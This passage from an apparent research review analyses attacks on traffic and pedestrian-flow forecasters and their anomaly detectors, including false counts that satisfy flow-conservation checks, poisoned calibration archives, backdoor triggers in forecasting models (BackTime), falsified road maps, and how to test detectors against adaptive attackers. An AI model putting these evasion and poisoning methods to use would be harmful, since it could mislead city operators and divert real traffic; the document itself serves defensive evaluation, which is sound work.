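A device budget may also overestimate how many devices an attacker needs, because the Beijing data count a car each time it crosses a boundary. A car that crosses between two cells once a minute, and reports its position often enough, adds 15 arrivals to each cell in half an hour. About 67 such cars could add 1,000 arrivals, the largest count the forecaster can represent, to each cell.

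Ali and colleagues also report how often CaV-detect accepted the physical attacks. They tested planned changes to the counts and did not move any devices. If position fixes are frequent enough, real movements always satisfy the flow check, so no fleet could have carried out a plan that the check rejects. An attacker who starts from possible journeys avoids making such plans.

### A bias that grows slowly

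The Melbourne tests included an attack that adds a bias to each compromised counter and increases it steadily for 30 days. The paper's text describes this ramp as effectively invisible within a week for every method, but its results table shows that most of these attacks were detected in that time. With conservation, the median detection delay was 79 hours and 26% of attacks went undetected for the whole week, compared with 88 hours and 31% without it.

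The text is probably closer to the truth. Independent false alarms alone would have given a median delay of 63 hours and missed only 16% of attacks. The detector did worse, so its alarms are no evidence that it detected the ramp. A 30-day ramp reaches only 11% of its final size after 79 hours and 23% after a week. If the attacker is building up to 100 extra people an hour, the bias at those times is 11 and 23 people, well below the model's ordinary prediction error of about 55.

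The test stops after a week, so it does not show whether the detector would catch the full bias later. By then the model may have adjusted its predictions to the false counts, and the adaptive threshold may have risen.

A balance between directly measured flows exposes even a gradual attack once the false count exceeds the residual the operator allows. Suppose every arm of a junction has a counter and the operator allows a residual of 50 vehicles an hour for ordinary miscounting. If an attacker adds five vehicles an hour to one exit on the first day, ten on the second and so on, the residual passes 50 on the eleventh day. This assumes that the residual started at zero and that the operator keeps the limit fixed. If the operator recalculates each counter's normal surplus every week, the correction will absorb the false increase as it grows.

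### Poisoned records

False data can corrupt a check that learns from past data. In Melbourne, the archive determines the alarm threshold, each counter's normal prediction error and the limits on how many people each junction can absorb. As with the rolling buffer, 44 false hours would be enough to let an attacker choose the threshold. An attacker who lowered one counter's readings throughout the training period might also cause the model to treat a regular loss of people into a nearby building as normal, which would allow the same falsification later.

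Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues say their weakest assumption is that the calibration period is clean. The archive is old data, so the operator has time to compare it with manual counts, backups or shop receipts before using it, but no audit can prove that it is clean.

An attacker can also tamper with the forecaster's training data. In a backdoor attack, the attacker inserts a pattern, called a trigger, at many points in the data and changes the readings that follow it. The forecaster learns to predict those changes whenever the trigger appears, and otherwise forecasts normally. BackTime, published in 2024, was the first attack of this kind on models that forecast many related series at once.

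*The Target Betrays the Trigger* (Obioma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested BackTime on three sets of Californian vehicle counts. The attacker altered 30% of the sensors, and the planted events started at 3% of the time steps in the training data. The table gives the share of forecasts that were closer to the attacker's target than to what really happened, averaged over six forecasters. The last column shows the result after a defence called SafeTime.

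| Data set | No trigger | Trigger | Trigger, with SafeTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 18% | 79% | 16% |
| PEMS04 | 21% | 71% | 20% |
| PEMS08 | 22% | 75% | 20% |

Checking the live readings for balance may not help, because the damage is already in the forecaster's weights and the trigger can be small. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) suggests that an attacker could even produce a trigger with real traffic, by controlling the flow at an intersection. Such a trigger would balance because the vehicles really moved. However, the paper's method writes the trigger into the data, so it is unclear how precisely an attacker could reproduce one on the road.

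Their attack can also delay the false forecast by a different amount on each road, for example to show congestion on the detours before it appears on the main highway. The attack looks less threatening in the tests by Obioma and colleagues. Across their five data sets, which include weather and electricity, the trigger raised the attacker's success rate by 18.5 percentage points in forecasters trained on poisoned data and by 20.7 points in those trained on clean data. The trigger works mostly as an ordinary adversarial input, and the poisoning seems to add little. For BackTime, the corresponding figures are 64.4 and 11.5 points, so its poisoning does create a backdoor.

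### Finding the lesson the attacker planted

SafeTime exploits a weakness that an attacker cannot remove by changing the trigger. A forecaster trained to minimise squared error learns the average of what follows each pattern. To make a trigger raise the forecast by 40 vehicles, the attacker has to plant readings after it that are 40 higher on average. Individual copies can vary, but what they have in common has to recur in the training data.

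The defence looks for stretches of data that resemble one another more than readings from the same time of day on other days, so it doesn't treat every morning rush as an attack. It then estimates the flagged sensors' values from the unflagged ones and trains the forecaster to predict those estimates. On the three traffic data sets, it found every sensor that BackTime had altered, and the average error on clean data fell slightly. The defence relies on most sensors being unaltered and each being predictable from the others, which is usually true of freeway counts.

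Obioma and colleagues also tested attackers with full knowledge of the defence. On the electricity data, one backdoor remained almost fully effective, but only after the attacker cut the number of altered series from 96 to one. On PEMS03, an attack on one sensor with few planted events also got past the defence, though its trigger raised the success rate by only 13.5 points. Such small attacks still matter on roads, where an attacker may only want to divert traffic from a single street.

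A balance check on the training archive could supplement this search, but an attacker could plan for it by adding the same number of vehicles at every station along a section of freeway. Each stretch between stations would stay balanced, as in the three-street loop. A residual would appear only at the two ends of the section, where an unmetered ramp could hide it.

### Accurate readings, altered model or map

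An attacker who can change the forecaster doesn't need false readings. For example, the attacker could alter its weights to lower every Saturday night forecast for one square. The inputs would still be accurate, so every input check would accept them.

*BadTime* (2025) describes a backdoor attack in which the victim sends its data, model design and training settings to an outside service that the attacker runs. The attacker can change the data and the training procedure, but not the design, which the victim can inspect. Once the model is in use, the attacker activates the backdoor by writing a short trigger into a few sensors' readings. *TimeGuard* (2026), a defence against backdoors, calls this attack unrealistic because it assumes control of all the input variables, which usually come from many separate sources. But the attack as *BadTime* describes it requires control of only a few.

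Comparing the weights with a saved copy would reveal later tampering, but not a backdoor already present when the operator received the model. Comparing forecasts with what happened would reveal a bias that recurs every Saturday, but would give no warning of a backdoor that the attacker uses once.

The road map is another input an attacker could falsify, and it is easier to overlook than the counts. Many forecasters use it to determine which sensors should influence one another, and a balance check uses it to determine which flows should match. Suppose 600 vehicles enter a junction and 600 leave, and an attacker lowers one exit's count by 100. The residual would reveal the change unless the map also showed a side street without a counter, which could have taken the missing 100. An attacker could therefore hide the false count by adding a nonexistent street to the map.

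Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues built their street network from OpenStreetMap, which volunteers edit, so a routine update could add a false street. Their attacker cannot change the model, and they did not test malicious edits. Their detector still caught most of the simple attacks when the distance-based graph replaced the street network, so an operator who tested only with those attacks might not notice that the map was wrong. Keeping a dated copy of the map and reviewing every change to streets near the counters would be an easy precaution.

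### Counters that close off an area

The City of Melbourne now publishes directional counts, which rule out the explanation that half the people walked in each direction. On most streets, however, 100 invented people walking east could still satisfy the balance, because they could have returned along a side street without a counter.

The balance equations determine how many constraints a set of directional counters provides. If removing every metered street from the map leaves *p* separate pieces, and the sources and sinks are known, the counters give *p* − 1 independent equations. People can move freely within a piece along its unmetered streets, so only the total entering and leaving each piece matters.

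Metering all four arms of a crossroads separates it from the rest of the city, which gives two pieces and one equation. Metering all three streets of the loop gives three pieces and two equations, so the three readings can still vary in one independent direction, as before. If Melbourne's 58 metered streets leave the rest of the network in one piece, even directional counts would give no equation.

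Each balance equation reduces the dimension of the set of undetectable changes by at most one. An attacker who controls one counter on the boundary of a closed area can't change its count by more than the operator's allowance without being detected. An attacker who controls two counters on that boundary can move 100 arrivals from one to the other undetected, because the total stays the same. Adding counters that divide the area in two would expose this change if the streets with the two altered counts lead into different halves.

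The easiest sites to check have only one way in, such as a pier or a dead-end lane, so one directional counter is enough for a balance equation. The main difficulty is knowing how many people stay inside. Thousands of people can enter a stadium in the hour before a match and stay there, so many false counts could satisfy the balance. Nearly everyone leaves by the end of the day, so the check can use a much tighter limit on daily totals. Daily totals would suit attacks that increase false counts gradually, but they would come too late for an attack during the match.

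Counters that are best for estimating traffic may be useless for checking one another. In Melbourne, 5,830 well-chosen measurements would be just enough to recover every flow. With no spare measurements to check against, a false count would produce a different set of balanced flows, although some of these might be negative, which would reveal the attack. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues propose choosing counter sites to limit an attacker's damage rather than to cover more streets, but leave the method to future work.

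### Where to send a trusted sensor

A sensor that the attacker cannot reach is useful even if it does not help close off an area. On the three-street loop, a trusted count on any one street exposes the ten invented vehicles. On a larger network, a trusted count exposes every false loop that passes through its street. Ruling out all false loops would take m − n + 1 trusted sensors, so most cities will have to choose which streets to protect.

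*Sensing Resource Allocation Against Data-Poisoning Attacks in Traffic Routing* (Yu, Thorpe and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for choosing which roads to observe when resources such as drone flights are limited. The planner starts with a list of possible attacks, each with an average size and a spread for every road. The method calculates the best routing under each attack and groups attacks that call for similar routing, because telling them apart would make little difference to drivers. It then selects the observations that best separate the most similar pair of attacks from different groups. If several selections do this equally well, it chooses the one that best separates all the pairs on average. The planner uses the observations to judge which attack is under way and correct the routing.

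They demonstrated the method on a model of Anaheim, California, with 416 junctions and 914 road links. If the network is connected, exposing every false loop would take 914 − 416 + 1 = 499 trusted sensors, more than half the number of links. Choosing observations by their effect on routing is much more practical, but it depends on the planner's list. The method also assumes that the attack's random variation is independent from road to road, but an attacker who wants the readings to balance has to change the readings on several roads together. The planner could add particular false loops to the list by specifying their average sizes, starting with those that would change an important route.

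An attacker who knows where the trusted sensors are can choose a loop that avoids them. Moving the drones unpredictably between the most important roads would make that harder.

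## Testing a check against an attacker who knows it

The equations show that some false readings pass a balance check, but not how easily an attacker can find them or how much harm they do. Measuring this requires an experiment with an adaptive attacker, who knows the check and shapes the false readings to pass it. A blind attacker doesn't try to pass the check, so catching one is little evidence of how the check will perform once its design is public.

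### Where the standard comes from

Adaptive testing of detectors became standard in image recognition. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten published methods for detecting adversarial images against three kinds of attacker: one unaware of the detector, one who knew its design but not its trained weights, and one who knew everything about it. One method trains an image classifier to put adversarial images in an extra category. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the images from an attacker unaware of it, but an attacker who knew its weights succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger.

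Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten methods, although the best one forced the attacker to make changes about five times larger on one set of images. They regard the blind test as one any detector should pass easily, so a pass is no reason to trust a detector, though a failure is a good reason to reject it.

Other researchers took the advice, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested against adaptive attackers rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had been tested this way, and bypassed every one. The designers had often reused an attack built to beat an earlier defence. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a later study that beat twelve published defences for language models more than 90% of the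 time. A tester therefore has to consider how hard the attacker tried, as well as what the attacker knew.

Balance checks are easier to test than these image detectors because they apply a stated rule. Anyone can work out which inputs the rule must accept, but the tester still has to measure how far those inputs can move a forecast.

### CaV-detect's adaptive tests

Ali and colleagues also tested their grid check against informed attackers, who knew the check but otherwise had the same access to the forecaster and its input as the blind attacker. The table gives the miss rates at a false-alarm rate of 0.5% or less.

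| Attack | History check alone | CaV-detect as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attacks, blind | 0% | 0% |
| Standard attacks, adapted | 100% | about 80–100% |
| CVPR | 100% | above 99.7% |

The adapted attacks are the three standard ones, modified to make the same change to every half-hour and to avoid breaking the flow inequalities. CVPR ("consistent, valid and physically-realizable") also matches each false arrival in a cell with a false departure from a nearby cell.

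Once under way, all of these attacks pass the history check because their changes stay the same. But an attacker who altered all six half-hours at the outset would contradict the clean copies already in storage. The attacker therefore has to add false counts as new data arrives, and these take two and a half hours to fill the window. This delay follows from the formula for the history check and is probably the main protection the check still provides against an informed attacker.

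CaV-detect flagged less than 0.3% of CVPR's inputs, which is within the rate allowed for clean data, so it could not distinguish them from ordinary traffic. A stricter balance check might not have helped, because the false arrivals and departures match and the city-wide totals still agree, apart from differences at the edge of the grid. Where the attack only adds devices, the maximum-flow test would also accept the inputs, since every false arrival has a possible origin. Both points are deductions from the paper's equations, as Ali and colleagues ran neither test.

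One adapted attack, the single-step method, did badly against T-GCN and ST-ResNet. CaV-detect caught every input it produced at the largest change limit, 100 devices per count. Ali and colleagues blame imprecise gradients, but a simpler reason may be where the gradients were calculated. A clean input breaks no inequality, and in most cells a slightly altered one doesn't either, so a gradient calculated there carries no information about the flow check. If the method started from the clean input, it was in effect not adapted to that check. The result is then more evidence that the flow check catches large, careless changes, but little evidence about changes made with knowledge of the check.

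The miss rates also don't measure how much harm the attacks do. In the blind tests, CVPR changed the forecast less than any of the standard attacks did. Having to respect the balance therefore limited the attacker, even though nearly every CVPR input passed the check. Ali and colleagues plot the forecast errors for each attack but do not calculate how much damage the check prevents.

### The informed attacker who got nowhere

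Ali and colleagues also tried an informed attacker who could change each half-hour differently and was penalized for failing either check. This attacker found no changes that moved the forecast appreciably. Ali and colleagues attribute this to the strictness of the checks, which they say produced "contradicting gradient updates", but they give no figures.

The failed attacker's search more likely got stuck. The other informed attackers in the same paper, facing the same forecasters and checks, found inputs that passed the checks and changed the forecast, and the failed attacker was allowed to use those same inputs.

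The size of the penalty supports the same conclusion. The software divides counts by 1,000, so a disagreement of one device in one count adds 0.001 to the history score. The attacker multiplied that score by 10¹⁰, which makes the penalty 10 million. The forecast has 2,048 numbers, each between 0 and 1, so even a perfect attack could improve the forecast part of the attacker's score by only about 2,048. Any step that changed the forecast but disturbed the history by a single device would make the total score much worse, and the next step would undo it.

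Carlini and Wagner had a similar problem with one of the ten detectors they tested, which runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flags images on which the answers vary. Their first informed attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. After investigating why, they changed what the attack's search minimised and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported a fairly good defence. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, found that attacks with two goals often overshoot one and miss the other. That fits an attacker who satisfied CaV-detect perfectly but did not change the forecast.

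Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test whether an attack is strong enough to evaluate a defense. They modify the defended model so that a successful adversarial input certainly exists, then run the original attack on it. If the attack can't find such an input, its failure against the original model is not evidence that the defense works. They examined thirteen published evaluations, and eleven failed this test. For detectors, they add a second test with the goal reversed, in which the attack has to find an input that the detector does flag. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one of the two tests but should not pass both.

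Testers don't need to plant a solution on the Beijing grid, because CVPR's inputs are known solutions. Ali and colleagues could rerun the failed search with a range of smaller penalties and see whether it does as well as CVPR. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) also offers a set of automatic warnings that the optimisation has gone wrong.

### How much damage conservation prevents

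Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues measured the harm directly with their attack margin, the fraction of the worst undetected damage that conservation prevents:

M(κ) = 1 − D(κ, λ) / D(κ, 0).

Here κ is the number of compromised counters, λ is the conservation weight and D is the worst damage found from an attacker who stays below the alarm threshold.

The damage is the sum of the absolute changes in the model's estimated flows over every street segment, divided by the total estimated flow. Suppose the model estimates 250 people on each of four streets, and an attack shifts the estimates to 300, 200, 250 and 250. The changes add up to 100, so the damage is 100 / 1,000 = 10%. The researchers call this the share of pedestrian-hours misattributed. Only 50 people are in the wrong place in this example, but each is counted twice, once where they are missing and once where they were added.

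The attacker has the same full knowledge as in the optimised attack. For each number of counters, the researchers attacked 20 different sets.

With one compromised counter, the attacker could misattribute 9.4% of the city's pedestrian-hours without the conservation check and 4.3% with it, a margin of 0.54. The margin falls to 0.39 with five compromised counters and 0.19 with twenty, about a third of the fleet. With twenty, the check reduces damage of 62.8% by about 12 percentage points.

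The conservation term prevents more damage in absolute terms when the attacker controls more counters, about 12 points compared with 5. But the 51% that remains is more than five times the damage an attacker with one counter could do without the term. The term therefore protects well against a single hacked device but only weakly against a breach of the whole system.

Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues attribute the decline to the attacker's greater freedom to invent flows with more counters. An attacker with one or two counters can hardly create a false pattern that both balances and changes the estimates, while one with twenty can create a pattern that nearly balances across a whole district. Increasing the weight λ doesn't solve this, since with five counters the margin peaked at λ = 10 and fell at higher weights.

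### Why the margin is not a guarantee

Both damage figures come from one attack algorithm, which improves its false readings step by step and can settle on a good solution that isn't the best, so the worst-case damage may be higher. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge this and call the margin "an estimate rather than a certificate". They also describe their damage figures as conservative, but underestimating the damage is optimistic from a defender's point of view.

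The margin could be wrong in either direction because it depends on the ratio of two such figures. For one counter, if a better search raised the damage with conservation from 4.3% to 6% but left the damage without it at 9.4%, the margin would fall from 0.54 to 0.36. If the search raised only the damage without conservation, from 9.4% to 12%, the margin would rise to 0.64.

The researchers expect a stronger attack to lower the margin, and they are probably right. Conservation adds a condition that the search must satisfy, so that is where the search is most likely to have missed a better attack. Their detection tests hint at this, since the optimised attack usually set off the alarm within a week only when the score included conservation. Chance may explain some of those alarms, but the search may also have had trouble finding attacks that stayed below the threshold.

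The margin could even be negative. The researchers set each detector's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate, so if adding conservation made the clean scores much noisier, the threshold would have to rise and might let a more damaging attack through. The margin was positive at every number of counters they tried, but this isn't mathematically guaranteed.

### Replacing the streets with distances

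Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues tested whether the protection came from conservation by replacing the street graph with one that links each place to its nearest neighbours on the map. With five compromised counters, the margin fell from 0.39 to 0.09.

The software can calculate a residual on either graph, but on the distance graph it has no physical meaning. For example, the distance graph may link two parallel streets 50 metres apart even if a solid row of buildings stops anyone from walking between them. Balancing flows over such links mostly favours estimates that vary smoothly from place to place, and an attacker can easily make false readings do that.

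This is the study's strongest evidence that the street layout matters. It doesn't isolate the effect on the alarm score, though, because the model also uses the graph to estimate the flows, so the estimates and the score changed together. A cleaner experiment would keep the real streets for the estimates and use the wrong graph only for the residual.

The experiment also shows why adaptive tests are worth running. Simple attacks gave little sign that the residual had become meaningless, and only an attacker who tried to evade the detector exposed the problem.

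### VetTraffic and the suspicion score

Zhang's main tests gave the attacker full knowledge of VetTraffic, the detector that flags suspicious speed readings for a forecaster. In a further test, the attacker also tried to keep the suspicion score low, which raised Graph WaveNet's forecast error on the target corridor in PEMS-BAY from 11.9 to 13.6 mph. With adversarial training and no detector, the error was 14.2 mph.

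This attacker cut VetTraffic's lead over adversarial training from 2.3 to 0.6 mph, cancelling about three-quarters of what the detector contributes. Zhang nevertheless concludes that the attacker gains little, because readings false enough to move the forecast cannot avoid suspicion. The remaining lead may not be real, because results in this setting varied between training runs with a standard deviation of up to 0.4 mph, and Zhang reports the test for only one forecaster and data set.

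The rise in error is also odd, because the new attacker had an extra goal to meet, which should make it harder to do damage. Most likely, the original search missed the most harmful readings, and the extra goal happened to steer the new search towards more harmful ones. Both searches also penalise implausible readings, which complicates the comparison, but the result suggests that 11.9 mph was not the worst case.

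Zhang's other test supports this. Zhang ran it to rule out gradient masking, where a defence appears strong only because it hides the gradients an attacker needs. VetTraffic's error rose steadily from 5.1 mph when the attack took 10 steps to 23.8 mph when it took 80. This is good evidence against masking, since an attack without useful gradients would not keep improving.

But the error had not levelled off. The main results used 40 steps, and doubling that to 80 doubled the error, if the longer attacks were on the same forecaster and data. Zhang gives no figure for adversarial training at 80 steps, so it is unclear whether VetTraffic still leads at that length. Even 80 steps is few compared with the 300 used in the Melbourne attacks and the 500 used in most of those on the Beijing grid.

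### A test protocol

The designer should finish the check before the test begins. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, so any later change to the defence requires a new attack. The specification includes the rule for updating the threshold. The Melbourne attack treats the threshold as fixed, but a patient attacker might push it up first.

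Detectors should have the same false-alarm rate when compared, because one that flags more clean data will also catch more attacks. Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting the detection rate at 1% false alarms. The rates measured in the test should match, as in the Melbourne comparisons, rather than the designers' target rates. Systems like VetTraffic, which adjust the forecast instead of withholding it, should also have equal forecast error on clean data.

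The main result should be the largest forecast error at the attacker's target among the inputs that the check accepts. A measure of city-wide damage can hide this error, as can an average over all sensors. If an attack doubled the estimated flow on 20 average street segments in Melbourne, the city-wide damage would be only 20 / 9,842, or 0.2%, even if those segments surrounded a stadium. Zhang measured the error at the target, but the other two studies averaged over the whole network.

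Attacks should vary in the number of compromised sensors, the size of the changes and the length of the search, and the search should continue until the error stops rising. The tester should also use more than one algorithm and keep the worst result for each input, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends. If one attack shifts two forecasts by 20 and 2 mph, and another shifts the same two by 4 and 18 mph, each attack averages 11 mph, but an attacker who can choose the stronger attack for each forecast averages 19 mph. The computing time is manageable, since each Melbourne attack took 12 minutes on a consumer graphics card and all the attacks behind the margins took 56 hours.

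At least one attack should have a shape that the check's designer did not use for training or tuning. Zhang's wider attacks are a start, but they are still false slowdowns on the same corridor. A slowly growing bias, or false flows that balance, would be a more demanding test. Ideally, someone other than the designer would create the attack, since Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, most of which had survived their own designers' attempts.

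Finally, the results should not rely on the point-adjusted F1 score, which a few lucky alarms can inflate. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) gives an extreme example in which a detector that assigned random scores to water-system data reached 0.96 while flagging only 0.17% of the time points. Under the Melbourne study's optimised attack, every detector scored between 0.91 and 0.96 on this measure. The researchers say that the same detectors differed four- to fivefold on every other measure, and under that attack their VUS-PR differed nearly sevenfold, from 0.07 to 0.48.

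VUS-PR is a better choice, provided the tester reports every run. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) gave random detectors several attempts and kept the best score. This sharply raised some of the newer measures, including the affiliation-based F1 score that the Melbourne study also uses, but barely changed VUS-PR on nearly all the data sets. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues avoid selecting the best run by averaging over five training runs.
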